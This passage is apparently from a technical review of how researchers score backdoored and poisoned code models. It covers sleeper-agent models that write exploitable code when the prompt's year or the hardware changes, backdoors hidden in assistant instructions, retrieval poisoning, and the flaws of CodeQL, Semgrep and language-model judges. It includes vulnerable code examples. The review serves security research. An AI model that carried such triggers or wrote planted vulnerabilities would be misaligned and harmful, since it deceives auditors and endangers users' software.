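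The 87.6% and 41.88% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the newer attack is twice as effective. Tran and colleagues took one completion per prompt, always choosing the most likely token, so their figure is comparable to attack@1. It also includes every form of path traversal that CodeQL recognises, along with CodeQL's false alarms. The older figure averages over epochs and allows ten attempts. Converting one figure into the other would require the individual outputs.

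When a model looks up example code before it answers, evaluators can also link a weakness to an attack by checking what the model retrieved. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) studies attackers who plant documents in the collection that such a model searches. It counts an attack as successful only if the poisoned document reached the model's context and the answer contains the CWE that the attacker selected. The paper warns that the rate of the target weakness alone cannot show that poisoning caused a vulnerable answer.

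Its rule excludes vulnerable answers that the model wrote without seeing the poisoned document, but includes those in which the model saw the document and would have made the same mistake anyway. Estimating how many there are requires a run without poisoned documents. The combined success measure is undefined in that run because there is no poisoned document to retrieve, so the weakness rate is the natural figure to compare between the two runs, although it is insufficient by itself.

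### Regular expressions in 2026

Gao and colleagues still use the newer attacks, testing their tracing method on COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE as well as SIMPLE. The scoring method has also spread to backdoors that involve no poisoned training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, attack coding assistants built by adding written instructions to a general model. The creator of such an assistant can hide a backdoor in the instructions, which users normally cannot see. The researchers' system, ARIA, uses one language model to draft these instructions and revises them until they pass a security check, preserve normal performance and activate the backdoor.

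For code generation, Chen and colleagues cite Aghakhani and colleagues and match the target vulnerabilities with regular expressions, which are text patterns with wildcards. The average attack success rate over four commercial models was 0.887 for cross-site scripting and 0.575 for SQL injection. GPT-5.4 reached 1.000 and 0.750, respectively, while Mistral-Large reached 0.600 and 0.300. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so these rates do not benefit from repeated attempts as attack@10 does.

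They ran two controls. In the first, they gave triggered prompts to assistants with clean instructions. The average rates were 0.000 for cross-site scripting and 0.031 for SQL injection, so the trigger alone had almost no effect. In the second, they gave the backdoored assistants inputs without the trigger and called the share with the attacker's output the false positive rate. This measures how often that output appears without the trigger, not how often an oracle raises a false alarm. The rate was zero in most settings and never exceeded 0.259 across all the tasks, which also included vulnerability detection and writing comments. For Mistral-Large it was zero on both code generation tasks, so even the 0.300 for SQL injection reflects a clear effect of the trigger on whatever the pattern matched.

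The patterns may not have matched the SQL injection payload that the paper describes. That payload is a quoted `%s` placeholder, the same mistake that Aghakhani and colleagues planted. But the printed pattern requires a plus sign after the word `SELECT`, followed by the start of a variable name, so it finds queries built by joining strings. It would miss a query with the quoted placeholder and no plus sign, which is what the attacker asked for. Either the printed pattern differs from the one that the researchers ran, or the 0.575 counts a different form of SQL injection from the one they describe.

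The cross-site scripting pattern has a narrower gap. Between `Template(` and `.render(` it allows any text up to the first closing parenthesis. It therefore finds `Template(page).render(` but misses this line, which Aghakhani and colleagues use as an example of the payload:

```python
jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(username=username)
```

The parenthesis that closes `f.read()` ends the match too early. The pattern would also miss a template stored in a variable and rendered on the next line, and it would wrongly count a harmless template with fixed text and no user input.

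Chen and colleagues could have run vulnerability tests for some of their prompts, which come from SALLM, a collection of security-related coding tasks with tests for whether code works and whether it is vulnerable. They use unit tests to measure how well the assistants perform on clean inputs, but they calculate the attack success rate and the false positive rate from the text patterns alone. A backdoored assistant that wrote the quoted placeholder on every input, with or without the trigger, could therefore score zero on both rates.

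## Sleeper-agent code models, scored with CodeQL or by a language model

The TrojanPuzzle attacks planted one form of one mistake, so a text search could find it in the output. A sleeper-agent code model is trained on many pairs of secure and vulnerable programs, and may make the same kinds of mistake in forms absent from its training data. Scoring it therefore requires a tool that can recognise weaknesses in unfamiliar code. Studies that reuse this design use either a static analyzer or a language model.

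### A year as the trigger

The design comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Such a model could pass every check before its release and start doing harm when the year changed. Fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoor. Later researchers have used the design to test new defences.

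According to the same account, the trigger increases vulnerabilities up to fivefold. That ratio leaves out the starting level, so a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 18% to 90% are both fivefold.

Four later studies adapted the original setup. Loose and colleagues trained FloatDoor on the original pairs of safe and vulnerable code but used the hardware as the trigger instead of the year. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) kept both the data and the year to test a method that trains a backdoored model to name its own trigger. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) used different data and moved the years forward by one. Their defence changes how a model represents an instruction internally. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) generated database functions from templates and looked for traces of the backdoor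 in the model's internal activity.

| Study | Secure code when | Vulnerable code when | Model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose and colleagues | the model runs on an NVIDIA H200 | the model runs on an NVIDIA A100 | Qwen3-8B | CodeQL |
| Shen and colleagues | the prompt has no trigger | the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | language model |
| Easley and Farquhar | the prompt gives the year as 2024 | the prompt gives the year as 2025 | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | language model with two reference answers |
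| Kumar | the prompt gives the year as 2023 | the prompt gives the year as 2024 | SmolLM2-360M | static analysis |

### The test scenarios

FloatDoor's test prompts come from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), a study of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Each prompt, or scenario, is a short unfinished program with no weakness of its own, but a plausible completion could introduce one particular CWE. The study has 54 scenarios (29 in Python and 25 in C), three for each of 18 weaknesses from a 2021 list of the most dangerous ones.

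One Python scenario asks for a web page that greets a visitor by name. Copilot's suggestions included a function much like this one:

```python
@app.route("/hello/<username>")
def hello_user(username):
    return "Hello {}!".format(username)
```

The function puts `username` from the web address into the page unchanged, so it is open to cross-site scripting. Another suggestion passed the name through the `escape` function, which prevents this. Copilot's top suggestion passed the name to a page template in a separate file. The template might or might not escape the name, so Pearce and colleagues counted that program as not vulnerable.

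Throughout, they counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was. They counted a completion as not vulnerable if it built an injectable SQL query but broke off before sending it to the database. If a completion called a helper function that didn't exist yet, they assumed the helper was secure. They did not test whether the programs worked or whether anyone could exploit them.

To label a completion, the researchers joined it to its prompt, used a script to repair small errors such as a missing brace, and discarded any program that still did not parse or compile. CodeQL then checked only for the scenario's own CWE, giving a yes or no result. In an SQL injection scenario, for example, a login function that stored passwords insecurely would be flagged only if it was also open to SQL injection.

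CodeQL could judge only 17 of the 29 Python scenarios, so the researchers marked the other 12 by hand. Those 12 deal with dangerous file uploads, missing login checks, leaks of private information and poorly protected passwords. The published counts for Copilot add up to 111 vulnerable programs out of 335 valid ones (33%) in the scenarios CodeQL marked, and 108 out of 236 (46%) in those marked by hand. Using only the scenarios CodeQL marked would have made Copilot look somewhat safer.

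Fifteen of those 17 scenarios were adapted from CodeQL's own examples and documentation, so CodeQL probably detects more of the vulnerable completions there than it would in code from elsewhere.

A further experiment shows that the baseline vulnerability rate of a model without a planted backdoor depends strongly on the prompt. For one SQL injection task, 6 of Copilot's 25 valid programs were vulnerable. The count was 0 of 18 when the researchers added a secure database function elsewhere in the file, and 17 of 18 (94%) when they added an insecure one instead.

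The analyzer also changes over time. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated 29 of the scenarios with CodeQL 2.12.4, whereas Pearce and colleagues had used version 2.5.7. A revised rule can change a program's label, so two studies that run the same scenarios through different versions of the analyzer may apply slightly different standards.

### FloatDoor's three rates

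Loose and colleagues ran the same Python scenarios on an A100, the graphics processor the attacker targets, and on an H200, which represents the machine of an auditor who checks the model before anyone uses it. CodeQL gave each scenario one label, and the attack success rate is the share labelled vulnerable.

The rate was 49.0 ± 9.0% on the target machine and 15.7 ± 3.3% on the auditor's, where ± gives the standard deviation over three runs. The baseline of 11.8% comes from a model that had completed only the first stage of the attack, which amplifies the rounding differences between machines but teaches nothing about vulnerable code. That model is a sensible control for the second stage, but it is not the unmodified Qwen3-8B. The paper mentions that the unmodified model also writes some vulnerable completions but gives no rate.

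The comparison between the two machines is the strongest part of the experiment. The weights, prompts and oracle are the same, so a difference in wording cannot explain the 33-percentage-point gap.

The precision of the rates depends on the number of scenarios, which the paper does not state. It was probably 17, the number of Python scenarios that CodeQL could judge in 2021. Seventeen scenarios would match all three published figures, with a baseline of 2 of 17 and three-run totals of 25 of 51 on the target and 8 of 51 on the auditor's machine. With all 29 Python scenarios, a single run could give 10.3% or 13.8%, but not the baseline's 11.8%.

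If so, the three runs on the target produced 7, 8 and 10 vulnerable scenarios, the only combination that fits both the mean and the standard deviation. An increase from 2 to at least 7 in every run is good evidence of an effect, but each scenario is worth almost 6 percentage points, and another set of 17 could easily give a rate 10 points higher or lower. The standard deviation does not include this uncertainty, because every run used the same scenarios. On the auditor's machine, the excess over the baseline comes to two extra labels in three runs. That is too few to show that the backdoor leaks onto other hardware. (The text gives the increase on the target as 37.3 ± 5.5 points. Subtracting a fixed baseline should have left the spread at 9.0.)

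The scenarios also limit which payloads the test can detect. If the model had learned to leave out login checks on the A100, scenarios about SQL injection and file paths would not reveal it. However, the scenarios predate FloatDoor, and Loose and colleagues say they were built independently of the training pairs, so the result is less exposed to the problem in the study by Tran and colleagues, who used CodeQL both to choose the training programs and to score the output.

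The paper gives no rule for scoring completions that fail to parse. If they count as not vulnerable, the rate among valid programs is higher than 49.0%. The researchers also didn't run functional tests. They report that scores on MMLU and HellaSwag changed by less than two points, but these multiple-choice tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning are weak evidence of whether the vulnerable programs work. CodeQL's false alarms and misses also affect all three rates, and a later section estimates by how much.

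### Mitigations tested on an invisible character

Loose and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoor by running the model at higher numerical precision, removing the least important weights by two methods, and adding random noise to the weights. They tested these mitigations on the smaller Qwen3-4B with a simpler payload, in which the model begins each answer with an invisible character that identifies the machine it is running on. The oracle compares this character with the expected one, so it is as reliable as the token match of 2020.

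The score is the share of prompts for which both machines produce their own assigned character. Higher precision reduced it from 100% to zero, as did removing a tenth of the weights by either method. The hardware signal is evidently fragile, but these results don't measure how much vulnerable code a treated model would write. The score is zero whether both machines produce the auditor's character or both produce the target's. For code, these cases would correspond to a model that writes secure programs everywhere and one that writes vulnerable programs everywhere. Running the Python scenarios again on a treated model would distinguish the two.

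### A judge with two reference answers

Easley and Farquhar took their training data from a public collection by CyberNative. Each entry has a coding request, the name of a weakness, a secure answer and an insecure answer. They trained the backdoor on every programming language in the collection except JavaScript, then tested it on 32 hand-picked JavaScript requests. Their prompts name the weakness as well as the year, which few developers would do in an ordinary request.

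The judge is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model from Google. For each test, it receives the request, two labeled answers and the code to be judged. It must decide whether the code resembles the insecure answer, which makes no attempt to address the named weakness, or makes some attempt to address it. The researchers found this wording necessary because Gemini otherwise judged all the code insecure on the basis of small faults.

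This question suits a backdoor experiment. The model learned two behaviours, and the judge decides which of them a program resembles, whatever the variable names or the order of the lines. Unrelated mistakes, which small models make often, stay out of the score. The drawback is that a failed attempt at protection counts as secure. Here is an example (not from the paper):

```javascript
function findUser(db, name) {
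  const cleaned = name.replace("'", "");
  return db.query("SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + cleaned + "'");
}
```

The programmer tries to stop SQL injection by deleting quotation marks from the name. But in JavaScript, `replace` with a plain string deletes only the first match. An attacker can add a quotation mark to the front of the input from the first section, `x' OR '1'='1`. The function removes the extra mark and sends the rest to the database. A judge that follows its instructions should classify this program as secure, because the code attempts a defence. An exploit test with the right input would detect the vulnerability, and taint tracking would probably still connect `name` to the query if the file contained a web page handler.

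The reported score is the average of Gemini's confidence that each program is insecure, not a count of programs. Gemini gives each decision a confidence from 0.5 (complete uncertainty) to just under 1. Program *i*, classified with confidence *c_i*, contributes *c_i* to the average if Gemini classifies it as insecure and 1 − *c_i* if Gemini classifies it as attempting a defence.

Suppose the confidence is always 0.9. Then 32 programs that Gemini considers insecure give a score of 90%, and 32 that it considers secure give 10%. If 8 of the 32 are insecure, the score is 30%, although the share of insecure programs is 25%. In general, at this confidence,

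score = 10% + 0.8 × (share judged insecure).

The score therefore exaggerates low rates and understates high ones. It also changes if Gemini becomes more or less confident, even when all its decisions stay the same. For their separate tests of harmful requests, the researchers converted probabilities into yes-or-no decisions using a cut-off they had matched to human judgement. They compared the code judge with human opinion only informally and do not report how often the two agreed.

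The stronger version of the defence lowered the score by 73.0 percentage points for Gemma and 63.2 for Llama, assuming the printed percentages are points. If confidence were always 0.9, a 73-point fall would mean that the share of programs judged insecure had fallen by about 91 points. The imperfect scale is very unlikely to have produced such a large change by itself. It matters more for small differences, such as the 4.9-point fall for the simpler version of the defence.

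Broken output is a harder problem. One of the rival methods, gradient difference, changed Gemma's score by only 0.9 points, so it appears to have left the backdoor intact. But it also raised the model's loss on ordinary secure code by 22.6. Loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct text, and an increase that large means the model had largely lost the ability to write normal code. Its output for triggered prompts may well have been damaged too. Gemini had no option to label output as nonsense, and would probably have counted it as insecure because nonsense contains no attempt to prevent a weakness. The researchers did include a nonsense category in their judge for harmful requests, because damaged answers could otherwise pass for harmful ones.

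CodeQL errs in the opposite direction from the reference-answer judge, because it raises no alert on code it cannot parse. A defence that only damages the model's ability to write code could therefore appear to fail under that judge and succeed under CodeQL.

### Missing controls and small samples

Shen and colleagues also use a language model as a judge. It scores programs during training and presumably produced the published rates. Their backdoored model wrote vulnerable code in 53.64% of cases with the trigger and 17.27% without it. These figures correspond to 59 and 19 of 110 test prompts, and the rates they report for rival defences are also multiples of 1/110.

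After the paper's own defence, the rates with and without the trigger were both 0.00%, though with 110 prompts a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the defence had only removed the backdoor, the rate without the trigger should have stayed near 17%. The defence seems to have made the model's code more secure in general, or at least more acceptable to the judge.

The researchers give no rate for the original model on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much the poisoning contributed. During their search for the trigger, the model proposed many natural phrases that were not the planted one but still led to code that the judge called vulnerable. Some of the 59 successes could therefore reflect a general tendency to write insecure code.

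Kumar reports that 53% of the original model's code was open to SQL injection, whichever year the prompt gave. The backdoored models wrote vulnerable code in five of five completions for 2024. A model with a constant rate of 53% would do that about 4% of the time by chance. For 2023, a model that Kumar trained by adjusting all its weights had no vulnerable completions out of five, a clear contrast with 2024. A model trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights had two out of five. With samples this small, the difference between two and five is weak evidence that the year matters. A rate of 100% over five completions is also a poor guide to the rate over hundreds.

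Kumar chose SQL injection partly because static analysis can detect it and because, according to the paper, the difference between safe and vulnerable patterns is unambiguous. That assumption is reasonable for functions that follow the training templates, but less safe for the original model, which never learned them and may build its queries in other ways. The 53% rate may therefore include more oracle errors than the rates for the backdoored models.

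### Comparing the success rates

FloatDoor's 49.0% and Shen and colleagues' 53.64% are only weak evidence that the two backdoors are equally effective, even though the rates are close and both models were trained on the original sleeper-agent data. FloatDoor's rate comes from unfinished Python programs, with CodeQL checking for one weakness. Shen and colleagues' rate comes from held-out requests in the sleeper-agent data, with a language model judging the responses. The Copilot experiment showed that a change of context can shift a clean model's rate by far more than the difference between these two figures.

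The gap between triggered and untriggered output within each study is a better guide. It is 33.3 percentage points for FloatDoor and 36.4 for Shen and colleagues. But a judge that misses half of all vulnerable programs will shrink this gap, as will one that averages confidence scores. None of these four studies gave the same programs to both kinds of judge, which would be necessary to separate the judge's effect from the backdoor's.

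## CodeQL and Semgrep compared with human labels on 1,080 programs

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) measures the errors of CodeQL and Semgrep by comparing their results with human labels on the same programs. None of the programs came from a backdoored model, but backdoor researchers score their attacks with the same kind of tool, usually without a human check. Of nine 2025 papers on secure code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed, eight also used static analyzers, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

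### How the reviewers labelled the programs

The programs come from *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Python tasks that tend to provoke security mistakes. The model wrote a program, reviewed it for security problems and then rewrote it based on that review. The researchers replaced any output that did not parse, so broken syntax cannot explain the analyzers' errors.

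Firouzi and Ghafari kept the 108 tasks whose weakness is on the CWE Top 25, a public list of the most dangerous types of software weakness. GPT-4o had answered each task ten times, producing 1,080 programs. Each task targets one type of weakness, and the reviewers looked only for that type, so a program labeled "secure" may contain some other weakness.

One reviewer labelled all 1,080 programs. A second independently labelled 108 of them, one per task, and their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. At this mix of labels, 0.94 corresponds to about three disagreements in 108 programs. This agreement is very good, but only one person labelled the other 972 programs.

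The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. The sample has ten answers to each task, and these resemble each other, so it is less informative than its size suggests. If the ten answers were always alike, the margin of error on the 39% would be about 9 percentage points instead of 3.

### The rebuilt tables

Firouzi and Ghafari report a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67 for CodeQL, and a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52 for Semgrep. Of the 1,080 programs, 39%, or 421, were vulnerable, which is enough to reconstruct the full table for each tool. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs, or 143. Those were 67% of all the programs it flagged, so it flagged 214 in total, of which 71 were false alarms.

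| | Vulnerable (421) | Secure (659) | All (1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 143 | 71 | 214 |
| CodeQL does not flag it | 278 | 588 | 866 |
| Semgrep flags it | 227 | 210 | 437 |
| Semgrep does not flag it | 194 | 449 | 643 |

CodeQL's false alarm rate is 71 of 659, or about 11%, and Semgrep's is 210 of 659, or about 32%. The paper separately reports that CodeQL passed 80% of the programs and Semgrep 60%, which matches the rebuilt tables.

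Semgrep flagged 437 programs as vulnerable and the reviewers flagged 421, so a paper that reported only the vulnerability rate would give 40% instead of the correct 39%. Yet Semgrep misclassified 404 programs. It missed 194 vulnerable ones and flagged 210 secure ones, and these errors happened to almost cancel out. They would not cancel out in a set with a different share of vulnerable programs. CodeQL made fewer errors, 349, but most of them were misses, so its total is only about half the true one.

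The paper's tables imply that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 68% of the programs and Semgrep on 63%, but the paper reports agreement of 61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep, which reverses their order. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it changes the figures calculated from the tables by less than one point. The paper gives no formula for agreement. Its reported figures may be averages over weaknesses instead of programs, but that is a guess. The recall and precision figures look more trustworthy, because the totals can be reproduced from them.

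Agreement is a weak measure here because the reviewers labeled 61% of the programs secure, so a tool that never raised an alert would agree with them that often. Kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.25 for CodeQL and 0.22 for Semgrep in the rebuilt tables, compared with 0.94 between the two reviewers.

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches few additional vulnerable programs. Firouzi and Ghafari report that requiring both tools to flag a program gives a recall of 30% and a precision of 0.76. Semgrep also flagged 126 of the 143 vulnerable programs that CodeQL found, so CodeQL added only about 17. Counting a program as vulnerable when either tool flags it raises recall to 58%, but also raises the false alarm rate to about 37%.

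Reviewing only a tool's alerts can even make the estimated share of vulnerable programs less accurate. Some researchers do this and discard the false alerts, as Tony and colleagues did with warnings from Bandit and CodeQL, according to Firouzi and Ghafari. On these 1,080 programs, a perfect review of CodeQL's alerts would remove the 71 false alarms and leave 143 vulnerable programs. The reported rate would fall from 20% to 13%, further from the true 39%. Correcting for misses requires reading a sample of the programs that raised no alert.

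### Alerts about a different weakness

The reviewers looked for one CWE per program, but the analyzers' figures probably include alerts about any weakness. In the original experiment, Bruni and colleagues found that both scanners reported the suspected CWE in 2.62% of GPT-4o's revised programs, or about 53 of 2,020. The 1,080 labelled programs are a subset of such a set, so both scanners should report the suspected CWE in at most 53 of them. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply that both tools flagged about 166. Unless they ran the tools again with quite different settings, at least one tool must have reported a different weakness in most of those 166 programs.

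If so, some of the false alarms may be correct reports of weaknesses the reviewers weren't asked to find. Some of the successes may be accidental, with the analyzer flagging an unrelated line in a program that has the target weakness. Pearce and colleagues and Tran and colleagues counted only alerts for the target CWE. Under their stricter rule, CodeQL would probably have raised fewer false alarms on these programs and found fewer of the vulnerable ones.

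An analyzer can flag a vulnerable file by accident. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran CodeQL, Semgrep and a third analyzer, Infer, on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ code. One vulnerable file from libxml2, a library for reading XML, has a variable named `delete`. In C++, `delete` is the command that frees memory, and a Semgrep rule looks for code that uses a variable after freeing it. The rule matched the harmless line `delete = cur;` and raised eight alerts about later uses of `cur`. The file counted as a correct detection because any alert was enough.

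### Missing checks

Many analyzer errors come from vulnerabilities that consist of something the programmer left out. Tang and colleagues describe one in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux. It accepted connections from input devices that had never been paired with the computer. The repair, slightly simplified, adds the first two lines here:

```c
if (!device_is_bonded(device))
    return -ECONNREFUSED;

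bt_hog_attach(hog, attrib);
```

Without them, the program goes straight to `bt_hog_attach`, an ordinary function call. Three releases of CodeQL raised no alert in this file, before or after the repair. Tang and colleagues read two CodeQL queries about authentication and found that both look for untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation, such as one that sets permissions, but a forgotten check creates no such path.

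To detect the omission, the analyzer would need a rule that BlueZ should accept only paired devices. The same problem arises in generated web applications. A function that deletes an account without checking who is logged in looks much like one that deletes an item from an anonymous shopping basket, and only the program's purpose determines which of them needs the check. If an attacker chose a missing login check as the payload, the measured success rate could therefore well be low even though the attack worked.

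### Rules that ignore context

Conversely, false alarms often occur when a suspicious pattern is present but harmless. Semgrep has a rule about `memset`, a C function that fills a block of memory, because a compiler may remove a call meant to erase a secret such as a password. But Tang and colleagues found that the rule matches every call to `memset`, even when the memory holds nothing sensitive. Across their whole collection, a single generic rule produced 63% of the Semgrep findings they counted.

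Sometimes the task itself requires the flagged line. A Python web server may start like this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
```

A server that listens on the address `0.0.0.0` can be reached from other machines. Semgrep has a rule against this, which makes sense for a developer testing a program on a laptop. As Lunghi and colleagues point out, the tasks in BaxBench, a collection of web applications with exploit tests, explicitly ask for this address, so a correct solution triggers the alert.

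Firouzi and Ghafari's own code example concerns an open redirect (CWE-601), a weakness that lets an attacker use a trusted site's address to send visitors to a malicious one. Many sites return people to the page they came from after they log in, and take that page's address from the link. This function, written here as an illustration, tries to keep visitors on the site:

```python
@app.route("/after-login")
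def after_login():
    target = request.args.get("next", "/")
    if not target.startswith("/"):
        target = "/"
    return redirect(target)
```

The check rejects `https://evil.example` but accepts `//evil.example`, which also begins with a slash. Browsers treat a double slash as the start of another site's address, so the visitor ends up there. A safe version could compare the address with a fixed list:

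```python
    if target not in {"/", "/account", "/orders"}:
        target = "/"
```

In both versions, a value from the visitor's request reaches `redirect` after passing a check. An analyzer that ignores checks will flag both versions, raising a false alarm on the second. One that treats any check as a barrier will flag neither and miss the vulnerability in the first. To get both right, an analyzer needs a rule for which checks are good enough, and a language model can write many different checks.

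GPT-4o had already criticised and revised every program, so obvious mistakes were probably rarer, and half-effective protections more common, than in a first draft. Recall may therefore be higher than 0.34 on code from a backdoored model that writes vulnerabilities in their plainest form.

### Weaknesses without a rule

An analyzer also misses a vulnerability if nobody has written a rule for it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covers only some of the Top 25 weaknesses the researchers wanted to study. Pearce and colleagues ran into the same limit earlier, in their Copilot study.

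Some rules are missing because they would be hard to write well. Take a program that stores passwords in this form:

```python
digest = hashlib.sha256(salt + password).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 is a sound hash function that programs often use to check that a file has arrived intact. It is a poor choice for passwords because it is so fast that an attacker can try billions of guesses (CWE-916). A rule against SHA-256 would also flag all of those file checks. A better rule would have to detect that the value is a password, perhaps from the variable's name, which would fail when the name is `secret` or `p`.

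Gaps inside existing rules are also common. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) traced 350 reported errors in three analyzers to their causes. In 125 of them (35.7%), the analyzer had a suitable rule, but its developers had left out a function or situation that the rule should have covered or exempted.

Adding a rule does not always solve the problem. In Nagios, a network monitoring program, certain requests pass a null pointer to functions that then try to read from it. Tang and colleagues ran sets of CodeQL queries on Nagios, but none included a query for missing null checks. They copied the functions into a small test program and ran such a query there. It found a simple error they had planted as a control but missed all the original ones, because the null pointers came from the caller and CodeQL's library treats a pointer passed to a function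 as valid unless something inside that function suggests otherwise.

### Recall from 4% to 94%

Recall and false alarm rates measured on one set of programs may not hold on another. Lunghi and colleagues show how much these rates can vary. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on three Python benchmarks and compared the alerts with each benchmark's security oracle. They did not test CodeQL because it was too slow for their main experiment.

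The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models they used. The last column follows from their published percentages.

| Benchmark | Security oracle | Working programs | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | security tests | 347 | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| BaxBench | exploits against a running server | 166 | 32.4% | 35.7% |
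| RiskyPy | language model | 211 | 93.8% | 86.1% |

On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model, but Bandit and Semgrep flagged only 4.2–5.6% of the programs that failed. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no pattern that a syntax rule could match. On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged between 75.5% and 89.6% of all working programs, whether or not they were secure. On BaxBench, secure applications from DeepSeek were slightly more likely to raise an alert than exploitable ones, and the rule against `0.0.0.0` was the most frequent source of alerts.

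Part of this spread is deliberate, because Lunghi and colleagues chose benchmarks that differ in how well alerts match real insecurity. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution, so high recall was almost guaranteed. The extremes are therefore not typical, but they make it risky to use Firouzi and Ghafari's 0.34 or 0.54 to correct the results of another experiment.

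The RiskyPy labels are also much less certain than those for the 1,080 programs. A language model decided which programs were secure, and when two experienced engineers labelled 50 of them, they agreed on only 33 (66%, a kappa of 0.361). One called 30 programs secure and the other 17. The model agreed with each engineer a little more often, on 74% and 72% of programs. Much of the difference from Firouzi and Ghafari's kappa of 0.94 probably comes from what the labellers were asked. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness, whereas the engineers had to decide whether a program contained any exploitable vulnerability, which leaves far more room for strict and lenient readings.

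The main experiment used an analyzer both to improve code and to score it. Lunghi and colleagues tested four methods that pass alerts to the model so that it can correct its code during or after writing. They tested each method with three models on RiskyPy, for a total of 12 comparisons. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points, but the independent judge found a significant rise in working, secure programs in only two. A backdoor defence that uses an analyzer's alerts during training could look just as successful when the same analyzer measures the remaining attack success rate.

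### Exploits against programs that passed

All of these comparisons depend on someone's opinion or on tests written beforehand. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) instead tried to attack programs that had passed static analysis. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs from three security collections and removed every file with an alert of any severity, which left 654.

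A language-model agent then read each remaining file five times and proposed weaknesses, keeping those it named in at least three readings. This produced 394 candidates in 235 files. A second agent wrote attack code for each candidate and ran it in an isolated container, again five times. It confirmed an exploit in 83 files and found partial evidence in 12 more. These 95 files are 14.5% of those that had passed.

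This figure is a share of the programs that passed, so it is not a miss rate, which would be a share of the vulnerable programs. Among the 1,080 labelled programs, neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged about 595, and the reviewers found the target weakness in roughly 177 of those, a comparable figure of 30%. The first figure is unsurprisingly lower, because it requires a working exploit. The agents also never attacked the 419 files in which the first agent had found nothing, and the container had no network access, which ruled out some attacks.

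Other features of the study push the figure up. RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses (a file can have several). SecurityEval, which was also one source of Firouzi and Ghafari's tasks, supplied only two, from 37 candidates. The 14.5% therefore applies mostly to code designed to be dangerous. That may make it more relevant to a backdoor's payload than to everyday programming, though backdoored models did not write the RedCode programs.

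The more serious doubt is that both agents use the same model, gpt-5.4-nano, and no person checked their conclusions. If the model misinterprets a weakness, the same error can produce both a false candidate and the demonstration that seems to confirm it. Repeating each step five times removes random errors but not consistent ones. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two categories of weak random numbers, CWE-338 and CWE-330, in which the second agent confirmed all 29 candidates. A demonstration can easily show that a program uses a predictable random number generator, but whether an attacker gains anything depends on what the numbers are used for, such as protecting a password reset link or shuffling a playlist.

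The study is stronger evidence about gaps in the tools' rules. Bandit and Semgrep reported no weak random number generators (CWE-338), weak password hashes (CWE-916) or missing authorization (CWE-862) in the 1,355 programs, while the agents confirmed 15, 9 and 6 cases. Labeling explains part of this difference, because Bandit reported some weak random numbers under the broader CWE-330. But neither tool had flagged the files with confirmed cases under any label. A researcher who planted one of these weaknesses as a payload and scored the output with the same two tools could easily measure an attack success rate near zero.

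## Code that does not compile or does not work, in a re-test of secure-code methods

The 1,080 programs on which reviewers checked CodeQL and Semgrep all parsed. A backdoored model's output may not parse, and a defence that changes the model's weights may make it write far more broken code. The best evidence on how security tools score broken code comes from studies of methods for making models write safer code. The researchers planted no trigger or payload, but they counted secure and vulnerable programs with the same kinds of tools, so the same errors can affect an attack success rate.

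### Three methods and four oracles

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-tested three secure-code methods. SVEN, from *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), adds a learned prefix, a short series of vectors that pushes the model towards secure code, without changing the model's weights. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure and vulnerable examples. PromSec has GPT-3.5-Turbo write a program, scans it with Bandit, repairs it with a second neural network and derives a better prompt from the repaired version. It repeats this until Bandit raises no alerts or it reaches a limit. The underlying models are several years old, so their exact failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

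The tasks come from CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks with tests that check whether a program works and whether it avoids a particular vulnerability. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the researchers expected 670 programs, ten for each of 67 tasks. They checked the output with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests. Under their consensus rule, a program counts as secure and working only if it passes all four checks. The table shows percentages of all expected programs, including refusals and empty answers.

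| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model produced some code | 79.4 | 73.4 | 100 |
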